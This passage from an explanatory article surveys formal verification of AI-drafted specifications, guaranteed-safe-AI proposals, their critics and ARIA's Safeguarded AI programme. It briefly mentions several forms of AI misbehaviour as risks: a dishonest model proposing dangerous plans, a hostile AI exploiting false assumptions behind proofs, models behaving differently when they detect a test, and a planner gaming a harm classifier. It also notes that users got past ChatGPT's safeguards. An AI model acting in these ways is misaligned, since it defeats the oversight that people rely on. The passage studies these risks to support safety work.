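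The tool's score is the average of two rates: the share of faithful pairs it accepts and the share of faulty pairs it rejects. The score ranges from 87.9% for Lean to 93.1% for Dafny. A single model that is given both sides of each pair scores between 79.6% and 84.0%, or up to 88.9% with a list of what to look for. The separation may matter less as models improve. In a variant where the second model is also given the formal statement, the strongest model tested gained almost nothing over a single call with the list.

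The tool accepts 91.7% of faithful Dafny pairs and rejects 94.5% of faulty ones. If a project had 1,000 formalized requirements and 50 were wrong, the tool would flag about 47 of the wrong ones and 79 of the correct ones at those rates. That would save reviewers a great deal of reading, but three wrong specifications would remain among the 874 accepted, which reviewers would have no reason to recheck. The real number could be higher, because the faulty pairs came from deliberate alterations, such as negating a theorem, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to detect.

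### Many formalizations, shared misreadings

Easterbrook and Callahan needed four people to get four versions of one sentence, but a language model can write a hundred at almost no cost. Optimists hope that comparing these versions will expose most mistakes.

The CLEVER audit partly supports this hope. Trying to prove programs against the references revealed only about half of the flawed ones, and comparing the references with newly written specifications exposed most of the rest. GPT-5.4 and Kimi together flagged 77 of the 81 flawed entries (80 with bad references and one with a bad helper function), even though the list came from Claude's runs. Most of the flawed references, which people wrote, contained errors in the use of Lean, whereas Claude's faulty specifications were mostly missing a condition. Because people and models made different kinds of mistakes, their versions are useful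 checks on each other.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence. Suppose a model misreads one requirement in ten. If its misreadings were independent, five formalizations would all be wrong about once in 100,000 requirements. If certain wording causes the same misreading every time, all five are wrong for one requirement in ten, and they agree, so a solver finds no disagreement for the user to resolve. "Remove duplicates" could easily be such a case, because Lahiri says a typical model keeps one copy of each value.

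Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so using several helps less than one might expect. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models whose errors were substantially correlated. Among the larger and more accurate models, errors were highly correlated even across providers. In the CLEVER audit, GPT-5.4 twice reproduced the mistake in the reference specification, and Kimi did so once. In these cases, the equivalence proofs succeeded because the generated and reference specifications were wrong in the same way.

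Asking a model for different readings solves part of the problem. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every reasonable reading of the problems where it had not yet matched CLEVER's reference, and it wrote up to four for each. The reference was sound for 24 of these problems, and one of Claude's readings matched it in nine. In the other 15, a user choosing from Claude's list would not have found the reading used in the reference.

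### Approval and fidelity

A person ultimately has to accept the specification. Tan's framework, published in October 2026, distinguishes this acceptance from the specification's *fidelity*, which is how well it represents the requirement. Acceptance is a recorded decision by somebody with the authority to make it. It can rest on good evidence, such as test cases, a clause-by-clause comparison or a second derivation, but the specification may still be wrong.

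Tan considers a process in which a model drafts an engineering design and an automatic gate admits it only if it satisfies the formal specification S. Let R be the requirement. The remaining risk is:

γ = P(S is true and R is false | the gate admits the draft)

Suppose the gate never makes a mistake about S, and people handle the rejected cases as well as they did before. Let p be the probability that the gate admits a draft, and q the rate at which the old process would have failed on the admitted cases. The probability of a satisfactory result then changes by:

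p × (q − γ)

If the gate admits 90% of drafts, and on those cases the old process failed 2% of the time and the new one fails 3% of the time (γ), the share of satisfactory designs changes by 0.9 × (0.02 − 0.03) = −0.009. The new process therefore produces nine more unsatisfactory designs per thousand, even though its checker is perfect. Tan warns that γ may be impossible to estimate exactly. It is also undefined where experts can reasonably disagree about whether a design meets the requirement.

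For requirements in ordinary language, Tan leaves the final decision on a model's formalization to an authorized person, with automatic checks for narrower points such as units or a threshold copied from a table. That person is responsible for the decision but can still get it wrong. Tan cites research in which both experts and novices relied too much on automated advice, and training alone did not prevent it. In another study, explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not they were correct.

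Reviewers who cannot read a formal specification can approve an English translation instead, but then they are relying on the model that translated it. Concrete cases are safer, because anyone can say whether a result such as [1, 3, 4] is what they wanted. However, reviewers see only the cases that a person or tool has chosen. Tan also warns that if reviewers check only what the formal specification leaves out, anything they wrongly believe it covers goes unchecked.

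### Keeping a specification up to date

A specification that was right at approval can become wrong when the system or its surroundings change. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "living assurance specification", a shared collection of requirements, assumptions and safety properties that engineers maintain throughout a system's life. Links would connect each sentence in a regulation to its formal version, and that version to the tests, proofs and runtime monitors that depend on it. Models would suggest entries and changes, which solvers, tests and people would check.

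The braking monitor switches to its fallback at 38 metres on a dry road. If the operator extends the service to rainy days, engineers could follow the links from "the road is dry" to the proof, the tests and the switching distance, which must rise to 64 metres at 20 m/s. Tan's framework similarly treats any change to a formalization as a new version and requires developers to re-evaluate every gate that uses it.

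Zheng and colleagues present this as a research agenda. They leave open how to resolve conflicts between requirements from different sources and how a specification should change when new conditions appear. Records from the road would help reveal false assumptions, but they show how the vehicle behaves, which may not be how it should behave. A model that updates the specification from those records may write the vehicle's faults into it, as models did with the faulty C programs. When the vehicle's behavior doesn't match the specification, somebody therefore has to decide which of the two to change.

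## Could general-purpose AI models be formally certified?

People and tools can check a specification that a language model writes. Certifying the model itself is harder because it answers questions on any subject, so nobody can list all its possible inputs or say which outputs are right. Nobody has proved a general-purpose model safe in any broad sense. Under the best-known proposal, most of the proofs would be about the plans or programs the model produces rather than its weights.

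### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods with three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* checks an output, or the whole system, against the specification and issues a certificate that others can audit.

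Let a be an output, such as a plan, and let W be the set of world models that people consider possible. A typical guarantee is:

P_w(carrying out a violates the specification) ≤ ε, for every w in W

The limit ε is the risk that people are willing to accept, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society settle by collective deliberation.

In terms of D, S ⊨ R, the world model is D written out in full. The safety specification is a formal version of R, because it concerns what happens in the world, not only what the machine does. The proof therefore covers more than most proofs in earlier sections, but it does not show that the world model is true or that the formal version of R matches what people meant.

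The guarantee doesn't depend on how developers trained the AI system or whether anyone understands it. If a dishonest model proposes a dangerous plan, the verifier will not find a proof and will block the plan. Runtime assurance has the same advantage, but its monitor checks the current state, whereas this verifier checks the plan's future effects.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would give. The weakest verifiers are ordinary tests. Only the top three of the eleven verifier levels give the strong guarantees the researchers want, such as a proved upper limit on the probability of failure. World models range from a simulator that nobody can interpret, through models that human experts have audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics.

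### Charging buses overnight

A bus depot shows how this could work. Suppose a language model plans the overnight charging of 20 electric buses, from 7 p.m. to 6 a.m. The world model consists of a few ranges:

- The depot's building uses between 50 and 100 kW.
- Each bus arrives with between 60 and 80 kWh in a battery that holds 350 kWh.
- Between 90% and 100% of the energy supplied to a bus reaches its battery.

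The specification is that the depot never draws more than 1,000 kW, no battery overfills, and every bus leaves with at least 300 kWh. Let x be the energy that the plan supplies to one bus. The worst cases give:

60 + 0.9x ≥ 300, so x ≥ 266.7 kWh

80 + x ≤ 350, so x ≤ 270 kWh

The chargers together may use at most 1,000 − 100 = 900 kW at any time. If the plan sets one power level per charger per hour, the verifier must check 11 hourly totals and 40 limits on individual buses. It could do this in a fraction of a second, regardless of how many parameters the planner has.

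The world model lists the possible building loads but not their probabilities, and the proof must cover every load. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling human behaviour the same way, because it is too complex for a model to be both accurate and readable.

They also show how to allow for a mistaken world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the depot's ranges fail on at most one night in 1,000. The chance of a whole year without a violation is then at least 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. Even with a perfect proof for each night, this figure depends on how well somebody measured the buses.

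The specification also leaves out cost, so a plan that buys all the electricity in the six most expensive hours could pass.

### "Do no harm" as a specification

Suppose the same language model gives medical advice, and its specification requires that the advice never harm anyone. The world model must predict what each reader will do with a reply and how that person's body will respond. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the model never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying that would require a reliable way to read a model's beliefs from its weights, which nobody has.

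People also disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose an operation kills 1% of patients, while the untreated disease kills 10%. A rule against advice that carries more than a 0.5% risk of death forbids recommending the operation. A rule that compares the advice with doing nothing permits the recommendation, although some of the patients who die in surgery would have survived the disease. Both rules are precise enough to use in a proof, but choosing between them is a moral judgment that formal verification cannot settle.

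Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and suggest several ways to handle this. Developers could use several specifications at once, learn one from data about human preferences, or write the top level in logic and use neural networks to recognize concepts such as "injured". With the last approach, the proof would show only that the plan never leads to a state that the network classifies as an injury. A planner that searches hard for high-scoring plans may find one that injures people in a way the network fails to detect. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn of it.

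Their more convincing reply is that many useful specifications don't mention harm. One of their examples is translating a program from C to Rust, where the specification is that both versions behave alike and the Rust version lacks certain security flaws. The world model in this case is little more than a description of the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

### Machines that demand a proof

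Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to build proof checks into hardware. Their central idea is *proof-carrying code*, a program that comes with a proof that it meets a given specification. A processor would check the proof before running the program, and would not run a program without one. Drones, chip factories and DNA synthesis machines would have similar checks, so a terrorist who got past one would still face the others. An AI could write the program and the proof, but not the checker. The checker can be very small, and one for the proof language Metamath has 300 lines of Python.

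Tegmark and Omohundro expect that developers would generally deploy ordinary code instead of neural networks. Developers would train a network to discover an algorithm, extract the algorithm as code, and prove properties of that code. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because networks are better than other software at learning but not at running what they have learned. This is plausible where a short algorithm exists, as it does for addition, but nobody has shown that one exists for recognizing pedestrians or holding a conversation. Extracted code with a billion unexplained constants would be as hard to verify as the network.

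"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that formal proof is the only safe path, starting from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI may find it. For a fully described finite machine, it is correct that a safety property with no proof can be violated. But the shortest proof might be too long for any computer to write down, so failing to find a proof is weak evidence that the machine is unsafe.

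Tegmark and Omohundro write that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what is provably impossible", but this holds only if the proof's assumptions are true. The crash bug in seL4 came from a false assumption behind a valid proof, and a hostile AI would look for such assumptions. They partly anticipate this problem by asking for formal models of the hardware and for sensors that detect tampering, but those models also rest on assumptions.

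### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that both proposals promise far more than engineers have ever achieved. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to check its software for internal bugs, but they had no proof that the craft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

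Dickson's main example is DNA synthesis. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a system that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that rate would need 1.4 billion terabytes.

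A reader commented under the article that Dickson had attacked the wrong target, since the proposal includes narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make certain known pathogens. Such a specification needs a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine, but no model of the human body. It does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. Dickson's objection therefore succeeds against the general screening system, which Dalrymple and colleagues do propose, but not against the limited one.

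The first of Dalrymple and colleagues' two broader replies is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing, for example, relies on the belief that the future will resemble the tests. But an explicit model can reflect uncertainty accurately and still be too broad to be useful. If it allows the depot's building to use anything up to 1,000 kW, no charging plan passes.

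The second argument is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would need an accurate picture of the world, so such a picture must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every route. The AI's picture might also be in a form that no person could audit.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that today's theories are accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. They concede that physics alone can't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

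Even with a good model, someone has to show that the proof applies to a particular machine. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that the synthesizer in the laboratory is the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. The user of an internet chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. He concludes that any such guarantee would need continuous physical inspection. Tamper detection and cryptographic identification could reduce the amount of inspection needed, but someone would still have to trust the factory.

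Dickson also doubted that AI would help in time. He conceded that it would get better at finding proofs, and the results on CLEVER show that it has. But he expected modelling and measurement to stay slow, and proof-writing models help little with either. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a similar middle position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but thinks many papers substantially overclaim.

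### The undecidability argument

Some critics think it is mathematically impossible to formally certify general-purpose AI models. They cite Rice's theorem (1953), under which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

Suppose a tool could determine, for every program, whether it ever opens a certain valve. Take any program P that doesn't touch the valve, and write a new program that runs P and then opens the valve. The new program opens the valve if and only if P finishes, so the tool could also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program, so no such tool can exist.

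The theorem rules out a tool that is always right about every program, but it still allows proofs about individual programs. A program with no instruction for operating the valve obviously never opens it, and the seL4 proof concerns a single kernel. A tool may also return "don't know", and a gatekeeper can reject whatever it can't prove. Developers then write programs that the tool can handle, as the railway engineers did when they banned pointers. Proof-carrying code similarly requires whoever writes the program to supply the proof.

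Verifying a language model by itself is a decidable problem. The model reads a limited number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and calculates the next one in a fixed number of steps, so a computer could in principle try every input. But with 50,000 possible tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs, far too many to try in practice. The problem can become undecidable when a model writes and runs its own programs without any limit on time or memory, but a gatekeeper can impose limits or require a proof for each program.

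*On Controllability of AI* also makes a weaker claim, that proving anything interesting about an extremely complex system is probably impossible in practice. These replies do not refute that claim, which the paper presents as an intuition. The evidence so far comes from very small models.

### Proofs about the models themselves

The verification competition's proofs about transformers covered only small changes to particular images. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proved lower bounds on a transformer's accuracy over all its inputs. Its models had one layer and only had to name the largest of a few numbers.

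Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them and counting the mistakes is a proof with an exact result, but each extra number makes it 64 times longer. Gross and colleagues found shorter proofs through *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour. If one part of the model gives more weight to larger numbers and another copies the number with the most weight, a proof can set limits for each part separately instead of trying every combination.

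The weights never fit such an explanation perfectly. The proof has to assume the worst about the part the explanation doesn't cover, and these worst-case errors add up from one step to the next. Shorter proofs therefore tended to guarantee a lower accuracy than the models actually had. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation as a key challenge, and a model with a hundred layers would have many more steps where errors could add up.

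In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes the other route, extraction. A tool analyzed a network that had learned to add and generated a Python program to express what the network had learned. The researchers then used Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof is about the Python program, so it guarantees nothing about the network unless the two always give the same answers.

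Developers of large models can offer statistical evidence. As with the obstacle detector for trains, 3,000 random trials without a failure support an upper limit of about one in 1,000 on the failure rate, whatever the size of the model. But within that limit, a service that handles a billion prompts a day could break a rule nearly a million times daily, and attackers do not choose their prompts at random. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI's testers spent months on ChatGPT and that users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A model might also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, in which case the results would not represent its behaviour in use.

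There is some theoretical reason to doubt that training can protect a model from attackers. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a theorem that if training makes an unwanted behaviour rarer without eliminating it, prompts can still bring the behaviour back. The theorem assumes a simplified model of how language models work.

### Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas in the sources described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple designed. Work began in mid-2024. According to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, the original plan was to keep a powerful AI inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower systems with mathematical guarantees. ARIA intended to give one organization £18 million for the machine learning work. It hoped a successful demonstration would build agreement that powerful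 AI should be used only through such a gatekeeper.

In April 2025, nine teams received funding to try the approach in particular industries. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one team's project, which resembles the bus depot on a national scale. The project aims to coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid, where a lack of safety guarantees has kept operators from using learned controllers.

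In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving so fast that he expected many of the required abilities to arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. It later dropped the second phase of the industrial projects but let the existing ones finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be false.

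Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who remains an adviser, as director. In the new plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, by having AI agents produce software with machine-checked proofs. This goal is more tractable because software has an exact meaning and much of the world model is a list of what attackers can do. It also moves away from certifying what a general-purpose model does, and instead has a proof checker inspect the software the model writes.

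Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions. Part of the tooling budget therefore goes to helping people examine these, for instance by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. Another part funds research on how groups with different attitudes to risk could agree on a specification.

The cybersecurity call ran from 18 May to 1 July 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists £2.5–3.5 million for each team that builds verified components and £2–3 million for a team that attacks them. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites more building teams to apply on a rolling basis and work in eight-week cycles, with attacks on each system. It does not yet name the winners of the first call.

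So far ARIA has reported groundwork but no deployed system with a guarantee. For example, a team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the industry's processes and begun work with industrial partners. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
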